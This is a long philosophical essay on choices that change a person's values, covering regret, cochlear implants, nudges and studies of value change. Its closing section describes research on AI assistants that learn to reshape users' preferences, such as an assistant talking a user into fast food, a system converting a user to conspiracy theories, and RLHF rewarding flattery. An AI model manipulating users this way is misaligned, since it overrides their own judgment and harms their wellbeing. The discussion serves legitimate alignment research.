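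The girl of fourteen would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had in her twenties. Harman thinks that having a child now would be unreasonable even though the girl would be glad either way. People also shouldn't simply choose whatever they would be *most* glad of. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. She should stop at four, because a fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. Yet she would be intensely glad of a fifth child once she had one, and only mildly glad to have stopped, because prudence doesn't arouse strong feelings as love does.

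### How each self values its own life

Pettigrew finds two faults in Deborah's reasoning, which some invented numbers make easier to see:

| | She conceives now | She waits |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah today | 2 | 10 |
| Deborah later, if she conceives now | 10 | 4 |
| Deborah later, if she waits | 4 | 10 |

One fault in her reasoning is that she ignores the top row, which shows what she wants today. Her later selves are equally satisfied with the children they have, so her present preference should break the tie. If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, conceiving now averages (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and waiting averages (10 + 10)/2 = 10.

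She also compares the wrong numbers. When she predicts that she'll be glad, she compares the 10 and the 4 in the middle row, which are the values one later self would give to two different lives. As in Aneri's case, Pettigrew counts only the value each later self gives to the life it actually leads, which here means comparing 10 with 10.

This also explains why Mary shouldn't choose what would make her most glad. With five children, she might value her life at 5 and the same life without the youngest at −20. With four, she might value her life at 8 and a life with a fifth child at 4. Her gladness is the gap between the two values, which is 25 with five children and 4 with four. But she values the life she has more highly if she stops at four, at 8 rather than 5.

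Harman and Pettigrew both think that Deborah should wait, but they would disagree if she didn't care today whether her child got cancer. Her options would then tie on Pettigrew's rule, so it would allow her to conceive now. Harman could still object that conceiving now is worse in ways that Deborah *ought* to care about. Pettigrew's answer also depends on how much Deborah would love each child. If nursing a sick child led her to value her life at 20 instead of 10, conceiving now would score 11 and beat waiting. Pettigrew could give such a changed self less weight, but it is hard to believe that this is why she should wait. Harman's explanation is better here, though it requires some view of what people ought to care about.

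Pettigrew and Harman also disagree about everyday choices. Pettigrew calls reasoning from later gladness "always deeply mistaken", even when someone is only deciding whether to go for a run. He argues that knowing you'll be glad you ran doesn't tell you how much you want to stay in now, or how much you would have valued an evening with a film. This seems too strict. Harman claims only that later gladness is evidence, and someone whose values won't change overnight can sensibly use it as a short cut.

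Pettigrew's taste pills isolate the mistaken comparison. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. One starts with Pill A, which makes people love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The other starts with Pill B, which makes people hate both but hate the chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. The diner's utilities might be:

| | Lemon sorbet | Dark chocolate |
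|---|---|---|
| After Pill A | 8 | 10 |
| After Pill B | −10 | −8 |

Whichever pill he takes, he will prefer chocolate to lemon. If he wants the dessert he will prefer, he should take Pill B and eat chocolate, which he will value at −8. But he should obviously take Pill A, because he will then value the lemon sorbet at 8, even though he will wish it were chocolate.

There is a complication, because a diner who took Pill A wouldn't really wish he had chosen the other menu. He knows that he would have hated the chocolate. He regrets only the flavour, so the example doesn't quite show that someone can choose rightly and wish he had chosen otherwise. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, has a better example for this, about a man who is deciding whether to adopt a child:

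| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before he decides | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After remaining childless | 120 | 128 |

This man prefers parenthood in every row. He would be glad if he adopted and would slightly regret not adopting. But parenthood would make him value his whole life far less, and Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay childless and live with the regret. If Pettigrew is right about this man, then the answer to a question Harman left open is that people shouldn't always do what they would be glad to have done and would regret not doing.

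To predict whether he will be glad, the man needs to know only how one later self will rank two lives. Pettigrew's comparison demands more because he also has to put the values of two selves on a single scale, as Aneri did.

### Self-reinforcing and self-frustrating choices

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call a choice self-reinforcing if the chooser will come to prefer whichever option she takes, as Deborah will. In a self-frustrating choice, she will come to prefer whichever option she rejected. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who has had a great novel in mind for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she'll wish that she had.

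As in Bykvist's marriage example, regret can't settle the choice. Suppose a writer now values a life with her novel at 8 and a life without it at 5, but once she has written it, she will value them at 4 and 6. If she gives both selves equal weight, writing scores (8 + 4)/2 = 6, while not writing scores 5 because her values would stay the same. So she should write the novel, even though she will later wish she hadn't. If writing made her such a harsh critic that she valued the life with the novel at only 1, writing would score 4.5 and she should not write it.

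Pettigrew argues that wishing for a different outcome is not the same as thinking one chose wrongly, so recommending something that a person knows she will regret need not be paradoxical. Cheragh may look at her shelf, wish the novel weren't there, and still agree that she was right to write it, given what it meant to her at the time. Decision theorists who object to choices that lead a person to regret them mean regret in the sense of thinking one chose wrongly.

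Pettigrew treats the writer's old and new standards as two sets of preferences. But if she becomes a better judge of novels by writing one, she already has evidence that her idea isn't as good as she thinks. She might still write the book to learn from it, and then her higher standards would be part of what she gained. She would have less reason to regret the book than Pettigrew supposes.

### Cochlear implants

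Parents of deaf babies often face a self-reinforcing choice. A cochlear implant electrically stimulates the auditory nerve and allows many profoundly deaf people to perceive speech, though it doesn't give them ordinary hearing. Doctors generally expect the best results for spoken language when a child has the surgery before age three, so the parents usually have to decide. According to *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015), about nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, which makes it hard for the parents to imagine their child's possible future.

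Harman imagines a couple whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They have deaf friends who don't wish they had been cured in infancy, because deafness has shaped their characters, interests and friendships. The couple expect Stevie to grow up feeling the same way, and they expect to love the man he becomes, so they conclude that they should refuse the implant. Some deaf advocates draw a more general conclusion. They are glad to be deaf, and reasonably so, and they infer that everyone should prefer deaf babies to stay deaf. They think anyone who wants to cure the babies must wish that deaf adults were different people.

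Harman thinks the advocates are right to value their lives but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Deafness has already shaped them but hasn't yet shaped Stevie, so his parents can't have the same reason to prefer that he be deaf. One can therefore love deaf people as they are and still choose an implant for a baby. She also believes that being deaf is worse than hearing, because what deaf culture offers doesn't outweigh what a deaf person misses. Her conclusion that Stevie's parents should choose the implant depends on this belief, though her objection to the advocates' argument doesn't.

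She doesn't think parents should remove every trait that makes a child's life harder. Racism and homophobia burden many Americans, but she denies that parents should change a child's race or sexual orientation if they could. She suggests that those burdens come almost entirely from prejudice, while some of the burdens of deafness would remain in a society without prejudice.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the assumption that a disabled life is generally a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that deafness is a "mere-difference" and not a "bad-difference". Harman notes that Barnes has criticised the objection that deaf people's approval of their lives is an adaptive preference, meaning that they have talked themselves out of wanting what they can't have. Harman agrees that their preference is not misguided. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive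 Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, likewise rejects blanket claims that adaptive preferences distort disabled people's judgments of their own lives.

If Barnes is right, Stevie's parents can't justify the implant just by saying that deafness is bad for him. But her view doesn't imply that they should refuse it. Barnes (2009) denies that it implies people may cause disabilities or withhold medical treatment for them. The main American association of deaf people has softened its position. It strongly criticised implants in 1993, but its 2000 statement emphasised that parents should make an informed choice.

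Howard doesn't share Harman's confidence that deafness is worse, but she agrees that the parents' reasoning is bad. She thinks they should ask whether Stevie will be glad, not just whether they will. Even then they could go wrong, and she illustrates this with a story about the Fratellini, a family of circus clowns. An old clown told a television audience that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and that he was grateful. Nobody would think the son's gratitude justified what the father did, even if the father had foreseen it. Howard argues that parents must consider how their child would feel in every relevant future, not only the one they have in mind.

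Stevie would probably be glad afterwards whether he grew up deaf or hearing. His case is harder than Deborah's because she has a present preference that can break the tie, while Stevie is a baby and has no view about whether to be deaf. The little Fratellini at least had a strong interest in not having his legs broken. Stevie's parents have preferences, but Pettigrew consults a present self because it is part of the person whose life is at stake, and the parents are not part of Stevie.

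The remaining question is how much Stevie would value each life while living it. Paul, who discusses cochlear implants in her 2014 book, gives reasons to doubt that anyone could compare the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies her argument about parenthood to implants and concludes that neither people who grow up deaf nor those who grow up with an implant can put a value on the other life, or claim that they would have been better off in it. But Pettigrew's comparison doesn't require anyone to value a life they haven't led. Researchers could ask deaf adults and adults with implants about their own lives, although the answers might not be on the same scale.

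Most of the best-known research on adaptation concerns people who became disabled later in life. In interviews that Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published in 1999, 54% of people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, far more than most outsiders would expect. But people can rate their lives highly and still have lost wellbeing when they became disabled. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas reported on surveys that followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain for years before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction with life fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little afterwards. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more adaptation in 2008. They estimated that people regained about 30% to 50% of the wellbeing they had lost, depending on how severe the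 disability was.

These findings are a good reason not to assume that people get used to everything. They apply much less to Stevie, who has never heard anything and so has no loss to get used to. Someone who goes deaf at forty has to rebuild a life organised around hearing, while Stevie could grow up with sign language as his first language, among other people who sign.

### Nudges that create their own approval

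Parents have to choose for a baby, but governments and employers also influence the choices of adults. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend steering people towards better choices without taking any options away. For example, a cafeteria can list healthy dishes first, because people tend to choose what they see first. Their test is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

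The test works well when people already want what the nudge helps them to do. Sunstein gives the example of a professor who keeps meaning to join her university's pension scheme and is delighted when it enrols her automatically. The test also works for a smoker who wants to quit and does so because of gruesome pictures on the packet. Sunstein thinks such cases are common. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control.

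However, Sunstein concedes that a nudge can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. In his example, an employee, also called Mary, starts in a cheap health plan with limited cover, likes it, and doesn't want to switch. If she had started in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked it just as much. He even recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He thinks the test is still useful because it rules out nudges that people resent afterwards. But it can't determine which plan should be Mary's default, and he sees no alternative to asking which would be better for her.

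Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that life-changing decisions raise the same difficulty, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that facts about people's welfare might settle such cases, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether one can compare such different lives.

Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a second man who is considering adoption. Unlike the first, he now prefers to remain childless, but he would come to value parenthood enormously:

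| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before he decides | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After remaining childless | 12 | 8 |

Suppose the government nudges him into adopting. He will be glad of it, so the nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test. But the government has steered him away from what he wanted and changed what he wants. Requiring his approval beforehand as well would protect him, but not the man in the earlier table, who prefers parenthood both before and after adopting and would end up with a life he valued at 12 instead of 120.

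Pettigrew keeps the requirement that people approve at both times but changes what counts as approval. He asks whether a nudge serves a person's decision-making utilities, which on his theory already average the values of the person's different selves. In his calculations, each man gives his present self three quarters of the weight when deciding. The second man's score for adopting is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38. The table adds what each man would conclude as a parent if he then gave three quarters of the weight to the parent he had become:

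| | Adopting | Remaining childless |
|---|---|---|
| First man, beforehand | 99 | 120 |
| First man, as a parent | 41 | 120 |
| Second man, beforehand | 38 | 12 |
| Second man, as a parent | 98 | 12 |

The government may therefore nudge the second man into adopting, but not the first. This is surprising, because Pettigrew introduced the second man as someone it seemed wrong to nudge. With these numbers, the nudge passes when judged beforehand as long as the man gives the parent he might become more than a thirtieth of the weight. Pettigrew can say that the man would be making a mistake by his own standards if he stayed childless, but this will persuade only people who accept that those standards include the values of someone he may never become.

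Officials would also have to know what weights he uses. Pettigrew thinks they could learn something from what people say and from their past choices. For example, a man who says he can't recognise himself in the parent he would become probably gives that self little weight. Many people have never settled on any weights. In their case, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that they would set their weights in a way that favoured it.

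Pettigrew sets this limit because he objects to giving governments the power to shape what their citizens want, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. His reason is not that the nudge would violate the man's autonomy. The new father would endorse his aims on reflection, and some theories of autonomy require only that. Pettigrew's objection is a good one, and it applies nearly as strongly when officials have only statistics about what people like the man would want.

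### Leaving other people to choose

Friends and relatives often have more influence than governments, though less power. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, Akhlaghi asks when someone may try to stop another person from making a transformative choice. In one example, Jill has a scholarship to a distant university, and her childhood sweetheart, Jack, wants her to stay in their village. In another, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a teacher, and his best friend, Shireen, wonders whether to talk him out of it.

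According to Akhlaghi, Shireen can't justify interfering by claiming that teaching would be bad for Siavash, or that it has a lower expected utility than his present job. Both justifications face the same two problems as the choice to become a parent: the value of the experience is unknown, and present and future interests may conflict. He argues that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they will become, and that others have a corresponding duty not to interfere. He calls this right revelatory autonomy, after Paul's idea of choosing for the sake of revelation, and bases it on the value of making oneself.

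This avoids having to choose between Siavash's selves, because the right belongs to the one facing the decision, whether or not he would later thank Shireen for stopping him. The right is limited. Anyone may stop a person who wants to discover what a killing spree is like, because the wrong to the victims outweighs the right. The right is stronger for choices that are more likely to change someone's core values, so it takes much more to justify interfering with Jill's degree than with somebody eating their first cheeseburger.

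More controversially, Akhlaghi thinks that even honest argument can violate this right. Shireen might press her case so early or so forcefully that Siavash has no chance to think for himself, or she might talk as if she knew what teaching would be like *for him*. The warning is fair, but it shouldn't stop her from telling him what teachers earn, or that two of her friends quit teaching within a year. And if Dougherty and colleagues are right that people can often estimate the value of an unfamiliar experience, Shireen may also be able to tell him something useful about how the job would suit him.

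Akhlaghi writes about people who try to prevent a transformative choice, but his reasons seem to count at least as strongly against nudging someone into one. On his view, the government should probably leave the second man to decide about adoption by himself, whatever the averages are, and it can do that by keeping quiet. Mary's employer doesn't have that option, because she will end up in some health plan by default unless she has to pick one herself.

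## Measuring whether a person's values have changed

In most of these examples, people know how their values will change because a philosopher has stipulated it. Real people have to estimate it, and if they estimate badly, a rule that weighs present selves against future ones can lead them to choose badly. Psychologists measure such changes mostly with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's work. People rate how important broad values are to them, including power, conformity, benevolence and self-direction (independence in thought and action). Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of her answers, because someone who rates everything a point higher than last year still has the same priorities.

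### Whether a job changes people or attracts them

Aneri expects police training to lead her to value conformity much more. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) looked for this change in real recruits. They surveyed trainees at an English police force in the second week of training, before they had worked alongside serving officers, and again nine months later, when they had done some police work. Thirty-nine trainees answered both times.

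The trainees had barely started, but they already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than 912 people of similar age in a national survey. The difference between the groups accounted for about 7% of the variation in these three values at that point and about 5% nine months later. None of the ten values on the questionnaire had changed significantly on average by then. So police work seems to attract people who value conformity, and the results don't support Aneri's expectation.

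The results don't refute her expectation either. The researchers calculated that the sample was only just large enough to detect a medium-sized change, and the trainees had more than a year of training left. They also arrived with the values the job calls for, so they had little reason to change. Someone who joined without those values might change more.

An average can also stay the same while individuals change. The trainees' ratings of security at the start correlated at only 0.12 with their ratings nine months later, so the first rating barely predicted the second. Bardi and colleagues suggest that security became more important to some trainees and less important to others, because police officers protect the public but put themselves in danger.

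The same researchers followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students from the start of their first year to the start of their third. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did, and neither group changed significantly in these respects. Prospective students showed the same differences 8 to 11 months before their courses began. The only hint of change was that psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year tended to value power more than they had before. This change in values may have led to their interest in management or resulted from it.

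The clearest change was among 151 Polish migrants to Britain, whom the researchers questioned within three months of arrival and twice more at nine-month intervals. At first, the migrants' values already differed from those of people in Poland, mostly in the direction of British values. Over the next year and a half, the difference between the migrants and the British public fell from 31% of the variation in values to 16%. But the migrants came to value self-direction more than British people did, having valued it about as much when they arrived. The analysis left out 40 people who had gone back to Poland, whose values may have changed differently.

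Bardi and colleagues think that values change most when many parts of life change together. A police officer who values independence can pursue it in his spare time, but a migrant has a new job, new neighbours and a new language all at once. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), which Bardi wrote with other colleagues, found that people's values changed more when they had been through more life-changing events. However, *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) found no such link in middle-aged adults over a decade, though many of them had been through difficult events. Age or the choice of questionnaire may explain the disagreement.

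### How well people predict their own changes

Aneri could also make the opposite mistake and expect too little change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages do this. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Everyone rated ten values. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to answer in ten years. The researchers compared the change that 18-year-olds predicted with the change that 28-year-olds remembered, and so on up the age range. At every stage, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but was still present among people over 50.

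According to the science writer David Berreby, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to part of this research. In another of the studies, people predicted whether their best friend and their favourite food, music, holiday and hobby would be the same in ten years. Suppose someone thinks each of the five has a 30% chance of changing. She expects one or two changes in total, but "the same" is still her best answer to every question, so the researchers would record her as predicting no change.

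A similar problem affects ratings of values. At 20, Effie was sure that by 30 she would either admire soldiering or think little of it, and she considered both equally likely. If she had to give a single rating for her future self, her best guess would be her current rating, even though she expected to change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking 1,163 other people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and they still found a gap between reported and predicted change.

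Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, made a different complaint, that the researchers had relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much anyone changed. Their one check used 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The Americans' two sets of answers correlated at 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In the French sample, present personality correlated at 0.51 with remembered personality and at 0.65 with predicted personality, so people's memories looked accurate but their predictions seemed to underestimate change. However, this check compared different people in different countries, and it covered only personality.

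In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) questioned 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 students who were about to graduate twice, four months apart. Participants rated their personalities and values each time. They also predicted their later answers at the start and recalled their earlier ones at the end. On average, across measures of personality, values and general knowledge, they changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they remembered. The difference between prediction and memory, on which the French study relied, was only 0.18.

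Researchers can also disagree about the same data. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of an American survey and concluded that most people had predicted their future satisfaction accurately or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that their critics had looked at averages. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same although both have changed. When they measured the size of each person's change regardless of direction, they found that people had underestimated it by 0.15 points.

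Their point about averages is right, but day-to-day variation in people's ratings can make their method overstate change. A woman whose satisfaction never changes might be equally likely to rate it 6 or 8 on any given day. Two ratings taken ten years apart would then differ by two points half the time, so she would seem to change by one point on average. If she correctly predicted no change, she would seem to have underestimated it. Her predicted change doesn't include this variation because she makes the prediction in the same sitting as her first rating. The results of Molouki and colleagues have the same weakness. It seems to matter, because the only measure that departed from their general pattern was a ten-item personality test, which gave much steadier results over two weeks than the shorter test they also used.

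People may well underestimate how much they will change, but probably by less than these studies suggest. A better estimate would require knowing how much people's answers vary when their values stay the same.

### Telling a change of mind from inconsistency

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

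When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would do so about 38% of the time, so 20% is a lot. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were less consistent when they found the choice harder or took more features into account.

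The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is more than random noise. This doesn't quite follow, because noise would produce much of the same pattern. If someone's values are fixed but her attention wanders a little, she will still answer the easy questions consistently and waver when two options are nearly equal to her.

A better test is to compare sessions separated by different lengths of time. A real change in values should make two sessions disagree more as the gap between them grows, whereas noise alone should make them disagree as much after two days as after eight. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement fell only slightly as the gap grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

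They then divided people at the midpoint on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated questions, and how steady their models were from session to session.

| | Consistent answers | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 147 people | 55 people |
| Shifting model | 49 people | 153 people |

People with consistent answers tended to rely more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a short cut. The 55 people with inconsistent answers but steady models kept weighing many features in much the same way, so they probably wavered over close calls without changing their principles. People with both inconsistent answers and unsteady models gave the features quite different weights from one session to the next. They also answered faster than the 55, possibly because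 they were careless. Keswani and colleagues accept that they can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

The difference affects how well a person's later choices can be predicted. The researchers trained small neural networks on each person's answers and tested them on answers they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for those who were steady in both. The researchers also trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. Their regression for the first session, assuming it uses the natural logarithm, implies that the networks got about 27% of the unsteady group's choices wrong after ten further questions and about 31% after 240. The corresponding figures for the steady group are about 15% and 17%.

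Most of the gap between the groups appeared almost immediately, and later change added only a few points. Over a week or so, inconsistency seems to have been a much bigger problem than changing values. That might not be true over ten years, and the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. A transplant doctor might be more consistent, or might have changed her mind for reasons she could explain.

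### A shift that had gone by the next task

An experiment with a comparison group can show what caused a change, which the studies of recruits and migrants could not. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas. In one, a person has to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a different part of a Schwartz questionnaire.

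For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first discussed the problem for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The people who had a conversation moved towards "personal focus", giving more weight to their own interests, achievements and freedom relative to tradition, security and the good of others. Compared with the people who only read, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The three chatbots had similar effects. Most of the movement came from higher ratings for power and achievement. Ratings for concern for others hardly changed, but fell relative to people's other values.

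After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference between the conversation groups and the comparison group was close to zero. The gap closed because the conversation groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the comparison group, which had only read something, rose by 0.11. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight lasting effect.

The cause of the shift is also unclear. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so people may have shifted because they thought for longer. The chatbots could also raise new considerations, while the fixed summary only restated those already in the dilemma. Participants were advising strangers and might have reacted differently to a dilemma of their own.

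Other effects have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot that was *trying* to change people's moral judgments shifted them for two weeks, and a 30-minute exercise whose effect on values was still detectable after four. The timing of a questionnaire therefore matters a great deal. A researcher who compared the groups straight after the conversation would have concluded that chatbots shift people's values, while one who waited for the next task would have found no clear difference.

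A brief shift can still have permanent results. Fernando needs only a few minutes to sign the form that gives a tenth of his pension to charity, and he can't undo it. If a conversation has just made him more concerned with his own interests, he may refuse an offer he would have accepted the day before.

### Whether a change is for the better

These studies can show that people's values changed, how much, and for how long. Some of the researchers also describe changes as improvements, which requires a further standard. Molouki and colleagues counted a higher rating for a personality trait or a value as an improvement because a separate group of 100 people had said they would be pleased by an increase in all five traits and in nine of the ten values, including power. On this measure, students who went on to decline had mostly not predicted it. In the first group of students, those whose personality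 ratings fell had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings fell by an average of 12.3.

The finding is useful to anyone who assumes that her future self will be a better version of her present one. But "better" here means what people say would please them. A student who stopped caring about power would count as having declined, even if she was glad of the change. The researchers also asked the second group of students which changes they themselves would consider improvements, and found the same overall pattern. This measure is fairer to each student, but it still relies on the standards she has when she answers, which may also change.

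Research on ageing raises the same difficulty. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that people became less materialistic and less self-interested as they grew older, and that over three years their rankings relative to one another on these values were nearly as stable as their rankings on personality traits. Fernanda, who expects to prefer charity to quirky portraits once she retires, could take this trend as a sign that her prediction is realistic, but it doesn't show that her retired self will be right. One of the scales on which people rose is called "Mature Values", which implies that the older people had the better values.

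Evidence about what causes values to change can help more. Surveys of people with and without land could test the young Russian's suspicion that owning it would cause him to lose his socialism. But he would still be relying on the view that self-interest is a bad reason to change one's politics, and a survey could not establish that.

How long a change lasts also doesn't show whether the earlier or the later priorities were correct. Rahman and colleagues compare their participants to a compass briefly deflected by a nearby magnet. A compass has a correct direction to return to, but the experiment shows only that people partly returned to their earlier priorities, not that those priorities were correct. Someone might realise during a ten-minute conversation that he has been neglecting his own ambitions for years, and forget it by the next day.

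## An AI assistant whose user changes

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant faces much the same question as the wife of Parfit's young Russian, who promised not to let her husband take back his gift to the peasants. Unlike her, though, the assistant may have helped to cause the change of mind. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) suppose that its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food regularly, without guilt, and approves of the assistant's influence, though her earlier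 self would have been horrified.

Alice's assistant is a value learner, an AI system that infers what a person wants and acts on it. Most methods for training such systems treat the person's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead developed a formal model in which preferences change and the system can influence them.

### Scores that change with the user

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s*′. A reward function gives the step a score, much as a utility function gives a value to an outcome. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

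Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects how she would judge an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the user as well as the world, so the model needs the probability of each new pair of states:

T(*s*′, θ′, given *s*, θ, *a*)

Each state of mind also has its own reward function, R(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), which scores every possible step, including steps the system takes while the user is in another state of mind. Alice's first self can therefore have a view about how the assistant should treat her later self.

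Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. Or it can do nothing, in which case he has his ordinary outlook at the next step. The two Bobs score these actions very differently:

| | Showing conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
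| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the outlook Bob has when the step begins. The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100 because Bob still has his ordinary outlook, but it converts him, so each later piece scores 100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Doing nothing would give totals of 10, 20 and 30. A system that looks two steps ahead will therefore leave Bob alone, while one that looks three or more steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

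It wouldn't help much if Bob objected more strongly. If he scored the first step at −1,000, converting him would still raise the total score for any system that looked at least thirteen steps ahead. Ordinary Bob could raise his objection in proportion to the horizon so that conversion never raised the total, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

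They also prove a more general result about systems that can permanently switch a user from one outlook to another. A system with a long enough horizon will always make the switch if the new outlook allows a higher long-run average score than it could achieve under the old one. The user's objection lowers the system's score for a limited time, but the gain continues for as long as the system runs.

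This way of scoring is essentially the Unchanging Utility Solution, under which Aneri should join the police. It is more worrying in an AI system than in a person choosing a career. Aneri has only two job offers, but a system that deals with a user every day can find many ways to change them, and this scoring rewards it for picking whichever makes them easiest to please. Carroll and colleagues think that some recommender systems already work roughly like this, because their developers train them to maximise clicks over time, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

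### Derek, who would hate being a poet

If Bob's initial self, ordinary Bob, scored every step, the system would choose inaction, because he scores three steps of conspiracy content at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30.

The same rule works badly for Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit's writing about his own early wish to be a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. His assistant could motivate him to start. He would then find that he hated the life and score each further step at −10. But his initial self still gives those steps a high score, so the assistant gets him writing and keeps him at it for as long as it can.

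Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure, but admit readers may disagree with their verdicts. Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy, and people sometimes have good reason to finish things they have stopped enjoying. Chinara wasn't irrational to start her novel even though she expected to stop caring about it. The clearer fault is that the assistant stopped listening to Derek once it learned his ambition, so he can never change his mind.

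### Eight ways to keep score

These two rules are among eight that Carroll and colleagues compare. The rules differ mainly in which state of mind they use to score each step. The table shows what each rule would lead a system to do, assuming the system looks at least three steps ahead unless the rule prevents it.

| Rule | Whose judgment it follows | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
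| Final reward | The user at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as he would have been at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
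| Myopic reward | The user now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user that the system could bring about | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Scoring by the final self gives a system even more reason to manipulate people than scoring in real time. Converting Bob is worthwhile after a single step, because he ends up scoring that step at 100 and his earlier objection is ignored. Derek's result is stranger, because the system keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. His old ambition returns in time for him to approve of the years he hated.

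Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People read finished answers and say which they prefer, and training rewards the chatbot for producing similar ones. A reader gives her opinion after the answer has affected her, so the chatbot can earn a good score by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving something out. The comparison is loose, since it treats every word of an answer as a small influence on the reader's state of mind, but it explains why such training can reward flattery.

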